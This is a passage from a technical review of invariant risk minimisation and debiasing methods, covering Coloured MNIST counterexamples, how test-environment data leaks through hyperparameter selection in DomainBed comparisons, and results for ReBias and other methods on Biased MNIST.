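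V-REx also avoids the counterexample, at least in the two-bit model with a very heavy penalty. In that model, the loss of any fixed predictor changes linearly with the colour error rate. A predictor with equal losses at two different rates therefore has the same loss at every rate, including 50%, where colour carries no information about the label. No predictor has a lower loss than the digit-only one at that rate, so no predictor with equal training losses can have a lower loss in training. This argument requires shape to be equally reliable in every environment. If the labels were noisier in one environment than in the other, the digit-only predictor would have unequal losses, and V-REx would penalise it.

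Fishr measures how much the loss gradient varies from image to image within each environment, and penalises differences in this variance between environments. A network that follows shape makes large errors equally often in both environments, but one that follows colour makes them more often in one than in the other, so its gradient variance differs between them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* drops the penalty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the final prediction is the average of their outputs. Training adjusts each classifier to lower the loss in its own environment while holding the others fixed. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the loss in its environment.

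*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and tends to overfit when it has few training environments. The paper proposes keeping the IRMv1 penalty but extrapolating it beyond the observed environments to simulate more varied training data.

### What happens with real networks and finite data

The calculations above assume unlimited data, perfect digit reading and perfect optimisation. Kamath and colleagues tested how much of the failure remains without these assumptions by training 100 networks per method with squared error and random settings. On the original task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training, though it did not match the ideal digit-only predictor. With the error rates from the counterexample, the two methods performed about equally, although the theory had predicted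 that IRMv1 would do worse.

The predicted failure was easier to see in a network with separate branches for the greyscale image and the colour, which is closer to the two-bit model. Kamath and colleagues also swapped the cues, so that colour had the stable link with the label and the digit had the unstable one. The swap leaves the two-bit equations unchanged, because either bit can stand for colour, but it changed how trained networks behaved. IRMv1 failed most clearly when colour was the stable cue and the network had separate branches. One likely reason is that a network can detect colour perfectly, so the stable cue is as clean as it is in the two-bit model.

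Finite data causes another problem, because exact invariance requires averages to match exactly and those of random samples never do. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments that all have a digit error of 0.25 and have colour errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Linear IRM finds the digit-only predictor. When they change the digit errors slightly to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and the colour errors to 0.105, 0.195 and 0.302, the only solution linear IRM finds is to predict zero for every image.

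The largest of these changes, half a percentage point, is about two or three standard deviations for an environment of 25,000 images, somewhat more than typical sampling noise. But any mismatch can have this effect if the constraint is strict. IRMv1 tolerates the mismatch when λ is moderate. As λ increased in the perturbed example, the solution stayed close to the unperturbed one and then abruptly became zero. λ must therefore be large enough to remove colour but small enough to keep the digit.

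### When the environments reveal too little

IRM can identify an unstable cue only from differences between environments, so it can't do this with a single training environment. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) reports a test of this case, in which colour disagreed with the label 5% of the time in training and 95% of the time at test. IRM and V-REx both scored 5.0%, the same as ordinary training and as a rule that uses only colour. Their formulas imply this result. V-REx penalises the variance of the losses across environments, which is zero when there is only one loss. IRM's penalty is zero at the lowest training loss, because rescaling the model's output can't reduce the loss further.

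Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, varied the difference between environments directly. When the colour-swap rates were the same in all environments, worst-group accuracy was 54% for ordinary training and 61% for IRM. When the rates differed by 0.8, it was 76% for ordinary training and 84% for IRM. Their coloured digits must have less label noise than the original Coloured MNIST, because some of their accuracies are far above 75%.

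Zhou and colleagues conclude that diverse environments are necessary, and they prove this for a linear model in which the stable features cannot be identified if the environments are identical. The digit results are weaker evidence that IRM exploits the diversity, because its lead over ordinary training was 7 points when the environments were identical and 8 points when they differed greatly. Ordinary training improved almost as much as IRM did. If the data consists of two equally large environments, the explanation is simple: swap rates that differ by 0.8 must average between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data.

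Environments can also differ in ways that do not affect the shortcut. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) gave every digit two training colours that no other digit shared. They tested IRM on two of the digits, splitting the data into environments in two ways. The first used four environments, each with a single colour per digit. The second used two environments that mixed each digit's colours 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, even after they replaced the original network with a convolutional one, while a greyscale network worked perfectly.

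Exact IRM would also fail in this way. Each colour belongs to the same digit in all of these environments, even though its frequency changes, so colour is a stable cue by IRM's definition. Galstyan and colleagues believe that no method could identify the shortcut in their setup without being told which variable it is.

### When the environment itself predicts the label

Environments can be too different as well as too similar. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built Coloured MNIST Plus to show this in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*. It keeps the 25% label flips but uses three colours, and it makes the environment predictive of the label, because 90% of labels are low in the first training environment and 10% in the second. A parameter ρ sets the strength of the colour cue. Low images are green with probability ρ in the first environment and blue with probability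 ρ in the second, and high images are red with probability ρ in both. At test, the two labels are equally common and 80% of low images are red. The rule "red means high" is then right only 20% of the time.

IRM's condition constrains only feature values that occur in both environments, so a network can satisfy it by producing different values in each. A network can come close to this by using colour to guess the environment, since green mostly appears in the first and blue in the second. The guess also helps prediction, because the environment predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and shape only 75%. In the original task, low and high labels are equally common in both environments and the colours are similar, so encoding the environment doesn't help in this way.

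| Test accuracy on Coloured MNIST Plus | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with feature matching (adversarial) | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Feature matching alone (adversarial) | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

IRM still beats ordinary training by more than 20 points, but at the two higher settings it is no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues also made a series of datasets between the original and the new one, and IRM's accuracy fell gradually along the series. These accuracies fit their explanation but do not directly measure whether the features overlap. Balancing the number of low and high labels in each environment did not help.

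Their remedy adds a second penalty, which pushes images with the same label to have similar features in both environments. A network whose features encode the environment cannot meet this requirement. One version trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, and trains the main network to prevent this. Using both penalties nearly matches the greyscale network at ρ = 0.8, but the gain disappears at ρ = 0.9. Feature matching alone does about as badly as ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected methods of this type to solve the original Coloured MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits is the same in all of its environments.

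### When the colour arises in a different way

In the original task, the label determines the colour. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, call this the anticausal version and compare it with three others with different causal structures. They trained on 1,000 to 60,000 images, with ten runs at each size.

In the covariate-shift version of Coloured MNIST, the labels are clean and the colours start out random. Selectively discarding images then leaves most of one class red and most of the other green, which creates a strong correlation between colour and label. The correct label for each image is still the same in every environment. Because the labels are clean, colour cannot improve the predictions of a network that correctly identifies the digit. IRM and ordinary training performed about equally on this version, as the theory of Ahuja and colleagues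 predicts.

In the harder, confounded version, colour depends on whether the label was flipped, not on the label itself. If a digit is green, its label is probably wrong, and if it is red, its label is probably right. Colour alone therefore carries almost no information about the label, but a rule that trusts the shape of red digits and reverses the answer for green ones is 90% and 80% accurate in the two training environments. The colours are reversed at test, so the rule is only 10% accurate there. Test error was about 70% with ordinary training and about 45% with IRM, compared with 25% for perfect use of shape alone. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that IRM may need more data to remove this kind of cue.

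IRM also beat ordinary training on the fourth version, which mixes the anticausal and confounded mechanisms. Ordinary training did poorly on all three versions with noisy labels, regardless of the amount of data. Ahuja and colleagues note that many real datasets may lack anticausal features, for example when people label existing images. The covariate-shift version, where IRM had no clear advantage, may be a closer match for such data.

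## Do the gains survive when the test data cannot guide tuning?

IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST disappears when researchers tune it without data from the test environment, where the colours are reversed. In the main comparison of tuning rules, IRM and ordinary training both score about 10% on the test environment when tuned without its data. When researchers tune on data from the test environment, a practice called oracle selection, IRM scores 65.2% and ordinary training 30.0%.

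### Why held-out training data favours colour

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate and IRM's penalty weight λ. Researchers usually choose them by setting aside part of the training data, training a network with each of many settings, and keeping the setting whose network is most accurate on the images set aside.

On Coloured MNIST, the validation images held out from the training data have the same link between colour and label as the rest of that data. A colour-only network scores about 85% on them, while a network that reads every shape perfectly scores 75%. The usual practice of choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy therefore favours the colour network, and a larger validation set makes this outcome more certain.

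The choice of tuning data matters especially for λ. With a small λ, IRM is almost the same as ordinary training, which had the higher training accuracy in the original experiment. Tuning λ for accuracy in the training environments will therefore tend to select a value too small to have much effect.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the network. On Coloured MNIST, when the test data cannot guide tuning, both fitting the network and choosing its hyperparameters favour relying on colour, which is misleading at test time.

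### How Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, list the settings behind the original IRM result, which came from a random search of 50 trials:

- two hidden layers of 390 units
- a learning rate of about 0.00049 and a weight penalty of about 0.0011
- batches of 25,000 images, which is one whole environment
- 501 epochs, with λ jumping to about 91,257 at step 190

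Arjovsky and colleagues do not report which data guided their hyperparameter search, and their released code does not show it either. The code builds two training environments from 50,000 MNIST images and the reversed test environment from another 10,000. It holds out no images coloured as in training, and it prints accuracy on the reversed environment during training.

A λ of 91,257 lowers training accuracy by about 15 points, so these settings could not have won a search that ranked networks by accuracy in the training environments. The search must have used another criterion, most likely accuracy on the reversed environment, though a direct measure of invariance is also possible. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) notes that papers from this period often left unclear how hyperparameters were chosen, and that test data may have guided the choice. Gulrajani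 and Lopez-Paz, who both co-wrote the IRM paper, raise the same possibility about the field in general.

IRM also seems hard to tune by trial and error. In *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the code, the programmer asked users to report any settings that made training stable. The programmer later found that the original code jumps straight to the large penalty instead of raising it gradually, and concluded that training needs to start as ordinary training.

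Later methods used the original IRM settings. Ramé and colleagues replaced only IRM's penalty, as Krueger and colleagues had done for V-REx. Any information about the test environment in those settings therefore carried over to the new methods.

The settings may also suit only the original task. When Ramé and colleagues removed the label flips and kept the same settings, IRM scored 82.2% on the test data, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training and 95.3% for V-REx. They attribute IRM's result to a known weakness of the method when shape predicts the label perfectly. They did not search again for settings that suit this version, so unsuitable settings may also have contributed.

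### A comparison with three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a public testbed for methods that train on several environments and must then work in a new one. The July 2020 version covers seven datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training. They test on each environment in turn after training on the others.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" trained networks with 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and test environment. It split every environment 80:20, using the larger part for training and final scores and the smaller part for selection. It repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and splits, training 45,900 networks in total. The repetition helps show whether one method looks better than another just because its random search was luckier.

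They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The table shows what each rule would measure for two ideal classifiers when the reversed environment is the test environment.

| Selection rule | Data used for selection | Colour only | Perfect shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Held-out images from both training environments | 85% | 75% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training environment in turn, after training on the other | 85% | 75% |
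| Oracle | Held-out images from the test environment | 10% | 75% |

Only the oracle rule favours models that use shape. Leave-one-domain-out validation does not expose reliance on colour, because colour works well in both training environments. It also leaves IRM with a single training environment during selection, and IRM then has no advantage over ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one accuracy check for each combination, at the end of training, to keep the oracle rule from becoming training on the test data. The next table gives the results for Coloured MNIST. The results for individual environments are from the July 2020 version.

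| Rule and method | 10% of colours swapped | 20% swapped | 90% swapped (reversed) | Average, July 2020 | Average, published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain, ordinary training | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Training-domain, IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-out, ordinary training | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% | 36.7% |
| Leave-one-out, IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% | 40.3% |
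| Oracle, ordinary training | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| Oracle, IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 67.7% |

The last column comes from the published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), which expanded the comparison to 14 methods and 58,000 networks. Its averages are the better ones to quote, and Ramé and colleagues cite them. The conclusion changes little. IRM's lead with oracle selection shrinks from 11.7 to 9.9 points, and with training-domain selection the two methods are within about half a point in both versions.

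The search included penalties as strong as the original one. In the published version, λ ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about one IRM run in six had a λ above 10,000. The search range alone therefore probably does not explain the failure under training-domain selection.

### What the average of 52% hides

Ordinary training scored about 73% on two environments and 10% on the third. The average of 52% is close to chance, although none of the three scores is.

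The first two are easy because the training data then includes the reversed environment. With the 10% environment held out, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, or 45% overall. With the 20% environment held out, colour agrees with the label 50% of the time overall. Colour is therefore almost useless as a predictor, so ordinary training learns shape, and its 73% accuracy is close to the 75% limit set by the label flips.

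A method that fails completely on the reversed environment can therefore average up to 53.3%, while a perfect shape classifier averages 75%. Nearly all differences between methods must fall within this range of about 22 points. IRM's 11.7-point lead in the July average comes entirely from a 35-point lead on the reversed environment.

The leave-one-out scores near 50% have a different cause. Suppose the 10% environment is the test, so the training environments are the 20% one and the reversed one. A network trained on either of these alone learns a colour rule that fails in the other, where it scores 10% or 20%. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so leave-one-out selection favours networks that have barely learned. This probably explains why the final scores in the two easy environments are also close to 50%. The published average for ordinary training, 36.7%, matches the mean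 of 50%, 50% and 10%.

One method in the published version, adaptive risk minimization, stands out with training-domain selection, averaging 56.2%. It gives the network a summary of the current environment as an extra input. It scored 82.0% on the 10% environment, which is above the limit for shape, so it must be using colour there. Its training data for that test included one environment where colour was helpful and one where it was misleading, so the network could learn when to use it. It scored only 10.2% on the reversed environment, because colour was helpful in all the training data for that test.

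### The same methods on photographs

DomainBed also includes five datasets of photographs and other pictures. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita has camera-trap pictures of wild animals from four locations. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with other styles, such as clip art, paintings and sketches. For all five, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a much larger network, ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet. The scores below are from the published version.

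| Dataset | Ordinary training, training-domain | IRM, training-domain | Ordinary training, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5% | 52.0% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.7% | 84.5% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 63.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 28.0% |

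With training-domain selection, IRM is slightly ahead on two of the five picture datasets and behind on three. With oracle selection, which uses test data, it is behind on all five. The gap on DomainNet is large, but IRM's scores there varied a lot between repetitions.

The other methods did not do much better. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the network's features across environments, had the highest average accuracy over all seven datasets with training-domain selection, at 67.5% compared with 66.6% for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training from any method.

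Oracle selection improves ordinary training by at most 1.2 points on four of the picture datasets, but by 6.9 points on Terra Incognita. The July 2020 version suggests that Coloured MNIST is unusual because its environments change the link between image and label, which makes accuracy in the training environments a poor guide to accuracy at test. In the other datasets, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to an image.

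Coloured MNIST can still strongly affect a benchmark average. In the July version, IRM's oracle average over seven datasets was 69.2%, against 68.9% for ordinary training. Without Coloured MNIST, ordinary training leads by almost two points. Fishr leads CORAL by 70.8% to 69.2% with oracle selection, but Ramé and colleagues report that the lead narrows to 0.1 points without Coloured MNIST, at 71.1% to 71.0%.

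### What an oracle-selected result can show

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, because in practice the test environment is unknown, and anyone with enough labelled images from it could train on them instead. They recommend that researchers clearly label results that use oracle selection and never compare them with a baseline tuned without the same access.

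Oracle selection, which tunes on the reversed test environment, raised ordinary training's accuracy there from 10.0% to 30.0% with no change to the method. If Arjovsky and colleagues tuned only IRM this way, their 17.1% for ordinary training was too low for a fair comparison.

The leak explains at most part of IRM's advantage. Choosing one of 20 networks provides at most about 4.3 bits of information, and every method had the same access to the test data. On the reversed environment, Group DRO, which gives more weight to environments with larger errors, reached 37.4% accuracy, and MMD, which matches feature distributions across environments, reached 50.2%, both well below IRM's 65.2%. Oracle selection can yield a network that relies mostly on shape only if the method has produced one, and IRM did so more successfully than the other eight methods.

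The result is therefore good evidence that IRM can learn to classify digits by shape, but weak evidence that IRM would help someone who doesn't already know colour is unreliable. Someone who did know could convert the images to greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat such fixes as off-limits on synthetic datasets because the designer already knows which features will generalise. Using the test environment to choose λ indirectly provides some of the same knowledge.

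Tuning on a reversed environment can also favour a network that uses colour backwards. One version of Fishr, which applied the penalty only to the layers before the final classifier, reached 73.8% test accuracy but only 65.6% training accuracy. A network that ignored colour would score about the same on both, so this one must partly follow the opposite of the colour rule in the training data. A network that followed the opposite rule completely would score 90% on the reversed test data.

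Testing in a single reversed environment cannot distinguish this from true invariance. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* warns that badly chosen evaluation environments can give "a false sense of invariance" and proposes testing in varied environments. Yu also recommends several test environments, and adds that even under DomainBed's rules, test data could leak through the choice of search space.

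### Choosing settings without test data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. They mention two proposals from other researchers but do not test them. Krueger and colleagues suggest tuning on the environments of a different dataset, which can work only if the two datasets have similar shortcuts. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest choosing the network with the lowest training loss, including any penalty. This would not work for choosing λ. The minimum of IRM's total loss never falls as λ increases, so the rule would favour the smallest λ, which is ordinary training.

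The training environments of Coloured MNIST contain the information needed to choose a better network. V-REx uses it during training by penalising differences in loss between environments. A selection rule could similarly choose the most accurate network among those with nearly equal scores in the two environments. Accuracy matters because a network that guesses also has equal scores.

Such a rule could easily reject a colour-only network, but it would be imprecise. A fixed network's expected accuracy, like its loss, changes linearly with the colour-swap rate. The two training environments' rates differ by 10 percentage points, and their average is 75 points from the test rate, so a one-point gap between the training scores implies a 7.5-point change from the average training accuracy to the test accuracy. DomainBed sets aside about 4,700 images per environment for selection, so the measured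 gap varies randomly by about 0.9 points, which corresponds to roughly 7 points of test accuracy.

Any rule of this kind also needs an assumption about what stays the same at test. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, prove a general limit that applies here. For any predictor Q that sees only the image,

KL(P(Y | X, D) ‖ Q(Y | X)) ≥ I(Y; D | X),

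where X is the image, Y the label and D the environment. The left side is the predictor's average extra loss compared with the best predictor that also knows the environment. The right side measures how much the environment reveals about the label once the image is known. On Coloured MNIST this is a lot: a low red digit has the label "high" 57% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only about 4% of the time at test. No single predictor can be the best in all three.

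Choosing networks that score equally in each training environment assumes, as V-REx does, that shape is equally reliable in every environment. If a quarter of the labels were wrong in one training environment and a tenth in the other, a perfect shape classifier would score 75% and 90%. That gap is larger than the colour-only network's, so the rule would reject the shape classifier.

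## How strong must the colour cue be before a network relies on it?

On Biased MNIST, an ordinarily trained network relies almost entirely on colour when colour agrees with the digit in 99.9% of training images. At 99%, it classifies most digits by shape. In a training set of 60,000 images, colour conflicts with the digit in about 60 images at 99.9% and about 600 at 99%. With correction methods, a network can learn shape from fewer conflicting images. One method reaches 98.8% accuracy with none, but only by assuming that the easier cue to learn is the wrong one.

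### How Biased MNIST works

Bahng and colleagues assign each of the ten digits its own background colour. An image gets its digit's colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. The network has to name the digit.

At ρ = 1, colour identifies the digit perfectly. Bahng and colleagues train with four values of ρ from 0.99 to 0.999. Their unbiased test set uses ρ = 0.1, which makes all ten colours equally likely for every digit. Setting ρ to 0 would not remove the cue, because each colour would then rule out one digit.

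Unlike Coloured MNIST, Biased MNIST has no wrong labels, so shape is the more accurate cue at every setting below ρ = 1. But at ρ = 0.999, switching from colour to shape corrects the prediction for only one training image in a thousand.

### Accuracy at eight correlation strengths

Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the original code and added four weaker settings. The table gives their results for ordinary training, averaged over three runs.

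| ρ | Conflicting images among 60,000 | Per digit | Accuracy on the unbiased test set | Accuracy on conflicting test images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 60 | 6 | 10.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 18 | 48.6% | 43% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 30 | 73.0% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 600 | 60 | 88.1% | 87% |
| 0.98 | 1,200 | 120 | 93.6% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 300 | 96.9% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 6,000 | 600 | 98.1% | 98% |
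| 0.85 | 9,000 | 900 | 98.4% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the network gets every aligned test image right. These make up a tenth of the unbiased test set, so if c is the accuracy on conflicting images, the overall accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9c.

Results on a second test set support this assumption. Bahng and colleagues describe this set as having the same ρ as the training data, but nearly all its images must be aligned, because a network that can detect colour but not shape scored 99.8% on it at ρ = 0.85. If the description were correct, that network would have scored about 85%. The ordinarily trained networks scored at least 99.9% on this set at every setting.

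Most of the improvement in accuracy on conflicting test images happens between 60 and 600 conflicting training images. With 60, the network gets almost none of the conflicting test images right. There are 90 possible wrong pairings of digit and colour, so at least 30 of them never appear in training. With 180, each wrong pairing appears about twice on average, and the network gets over 40% of the conflicting test images right. With 600, which is 1% of the training set, it gets 87% right.

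Between 180 and 3,000 conflicting images, doubling their number roughly halves the error rate on the unbiased test set. Over this range, the number of conflicting images multiplied by the error in percent stays between about 7,200 and 9,400. Beyond 3,000, the gains are smaller because few errors are left to remove.

One explanation is that the network learns shape mainly from the conflicting images. Once it has learned the colours, it classifies the aligned images correctly, so most of the remaining loss comes from the conflicting ones. A large network can memorise 60 conflicting images one by one, without learning a general rule about shape. Memorising hundreds is harder, and features that work for many images at once become more useful.

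These experiments cannot show whether a network's reliance on colour depends on the number of conflicting images or on their share of the data, because every training set has 60,000 images. Keeping 600 conflicting images and varying the number of aligned ones would help separate the two.

### Why the threshold is not a fixed number

Four papers report results from ordinary training on Biased MNIST with the same type of network. The results agree closely at three settings but differ widely at the fourth.

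| Accuracy of ordinary training on the unbiased test set | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.997 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahng and colleagues (2020) | 89.1% | 72.1% | 33.4% | 10.4% |
| Chakraborty and Das (2021) | 88.1% | 73.0% | 48.6% | 10.2% |
| Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon* | 88.5% | 74.2% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out* | 88.9% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 10.0% |

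At ρ = 0.997 the results range from 33% to 66%. Even within the original experiment, the average of the three runs had a standard error of 12 points, compared with 0.1 points at ρ = 0.99. The curve is steepest here, and small differences in training have large effects. The training schedules also differed. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at this setting and kept the learning rate high for the first 80, whereas Bahng and colleagues trained for 80 epochs and cut the learning rate every 20.

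The length of training matters because networks learn colour long before shape. Nahon and colleagues examined networks at several points during training with ρ = 0.99. After ten training steps, or about 1,000 images, the network had fitted the colour cue perfectly and had learned nothing usable about shape. After ten epochs it scored only 16.7% on the unbiased test set, although fully trained networks in the same paper reached 88.5%. A researcher who stopped after ten epochs would conclude that a 99% cue is too strong for the network to overcome.

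Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, also measured how often a network's answers match the colour. Over most of the range of ρ, the answers on the training data matched the digit almost perfectly and the colour only as often as ρ implies. Near the top of the range this reversed quickly, and by ρ = 0.999 the answers followed the colour almost completely. Barbano and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does harm only if it is both easier to learn, the condition that Nam and colleagues had identified, and correlated strongly enough with the label.

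The threshold also varies between digit tasks. In the experiment by Nam and colleagues described earlier, colour agreed with the digit 99% of the time, and a network trained in the ordinary way scored 50.3%, compared with about 89% here. Their task coloured the strokes instead of the background, and their network was fully connected instead of convolutional, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

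### ReBias

Bahng and colleagues created Biased MNIST to test a correction method called ReBias. The designer builds a second network that can detect the shortcut cue but not the core cue, and trains the main network to produce features that differ from the second network's. ReBias needs no colour labels or separate environments.

On Biased MNIST the method works as follows.

1. The colour-bound network has four convolutional layers with 1×1 filters, each of which covers a single pixel. The network then averages its features over the whole image, which discards their positions. It can detect which colours an image contains, but not how they are arranged.
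2. The main network has the same layout but uses 7×7 filters, which cover enough of the image to detect strokes and curves.
3. For each batch of 256 images, training adjusts the main network to lower its classification loss plus a penalty for statistical dependence between the two networks' features.
4. Training then adjusts the colour-bound network to lower its own classification loss while raising the dependence. This keeps it a good detector of whatever colour information the main network still uses.

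Steps 3 and 4 alternate for 80 epochs.

The penalty is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It compares which pairs of images the two networks treat as similar. For images i and j in a batch of m, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of their features in the main network and Lᵢⱼ the similarity in the colour-bound network. Both are close to 1 for nearly identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. Subtracting each image's average similarity gives K̃ and L̃, and a simple estimate of the criterion is

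HSIC ≈ (1/(m − 1)²) Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ.

The sum is large if both networks treat the same pairs as similar. With unlimited data and the kind of similarity measure used here, HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are statistically independent. ReBias uses a version of the estimate corrected for small batches.

Suppose the colour-bound network gives similar features to two images with red backgrounds, a 0 and a 7. The penalty pushes the main network to give them different features. If a 7 on red and a 7 on blue look different to the colour-bound network, the penalty pushes the main network to treat them as similar. Writing f for the main network, g for the colour-bound one and ℒ for the classification loss, the full objective is

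minimise over f: ℒ(f) + λ · max over g of [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g · ℒ(g)],

with both weights, λ and λ_g, set to 1.

The penalty is limited because colour and digit almost always agree in the training data. Barbano and colleagues derive a formula for how much information a perfect digit classifier's predictions share with the colour. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gives 0.97 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.996 at ρ = 0.999. A network that classifies the training digits correctly therefore cannot be independent of colour. The penalty discourages using the digit's shape almost as much as using its colour, and only the images where colour and digit conflict distinguish the two.

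### The original results

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with three earlier methods. HEX removes texture information measured by a separate module. LearnedMixin and RUBi both use the predictions of a biased network. LearnedMixin combines them with the main network's predictions during training, and RUBi uses them to reweight the main network's outputs. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased test set, averaged over three runs.

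| ρ | Ordinary training | Colour-bound network | HEX | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 0.997 | 33.4% | 10.0% | 16.6% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.995 | 72.1% | 10.0% | 19.7% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 0.99 | 89.1% | 10.0% | 24.7% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% |
| Average | 51.2% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

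ReBias has the highest average, but this depends on which values of ρ are included. It leads clearly at the two highest values of ρ, but it is 14 points behind RUBi at 0.995 and slightly worse than ordinary training at 0.99.

LearnedMixin scored only 2.9% on the aligned test images at ρ = 0.999 and 33.6% at ρ = 0.99, while every other method except HEX scored almost 100%. It had apparently learned to avoid the answer that the colour suggests, even when that answer was right. This has little effect on its overall score, because only a tenth of the images in the unbiased test set are aligned. At ρ = 0.99, its overall score of 88.3% implies about 94% on conflicting images, which is higher than for any other method in the table.

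The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also had a large effect. In a separate set of runs, replacing the standard Adam optimiser with a variant called AdamP raised ReBias's score from 63.0% to 70.9% at ρ = 0.997, and from 22.9% to 30.5% at ρ = 0.999. Methods are therefore hard to compare unless they all use the same optimiser.

### The 2021 reproduction

Chakraborty and Das used the original code with the Adam optimiser. They could not include HEX in the comparison because no implementation was public, and they also left out LearnedMixin. The last column shows ReBias's lead over ordinary training.

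| ρ | RUBi | ReBias | ReBias minus ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4% | 21.1% | +10.9 points |
| 0.997 | 35.5% | 62.0% | +13.4 |
| 0.995 | 65.8% | 75.8% | +2.8 |
| 0.99 | 84.4% | 87.6% | −0.4 |
| 0.98 | 92.7% | 93.5% | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | 96.6% | 96.5% | −0.3 |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 97.9% | −0.2 |
| 0.85 | 98.5% | 98.2% | −0.2 |

ReBias helps only when ρ is 0.995 or higher, which means about 300 or fewer conflicting images. With more conflicting images, ordinary training does at least as well without a second network. Chakraborty and Das suggest that Biased MNIST may be too simple, because colour is easy to identify. Another reason is that ordinary training already scores 93.6% at ρ = 0.98, which leaves little room for improvement.

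Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the original values, but some differ by much more. Ordinary training at ρ = 0.997 scored 15 points higher than in the original, which could be chance given how much the original runs varied. RUBi at ρ = 0.995 scored 25 points lower, which is unlikely to be chance because the original standard error was only 0.4 points. The ReBias scores are all within about two points of the originals.

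Two later papers, one by Nahon and colleagues and one by De Moura Matos and colleagues, swap the original RUBi values, listing 43.0% for ρ = 0.995 and 90.4% for ρ = 0.997. Their tables therefore make RUBi look far better with 180 conflicting images than with 300.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet experiment. Bahng and colleagues had trained on photographs from nine ImageNet categories and reported that ReBias raised accuracy from 88.8% with ordinary training to 90.5%, on a measure that gives unusual textures more weight. Chakraborty and Das got 88.9% with ordinary training, but when they trained with ReBias, the gradients grew without limit after the first epoch and accuracy ended at 0%.

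The run probably failed because they used batches of 16 photographs, as their graphics card had too little memory for batches of 128. HSIC compares pairs of images within a batch, and a batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs while a batch of 16 contains only 120. Adding up the gradients from eight small batches did not help, since this still gives only 960 pairs. Bahng and colleagues confirmed that the method needs large batches. The failed run therefore leaves the original ImageNet result unconfirmed, but does not show that it was wrong.

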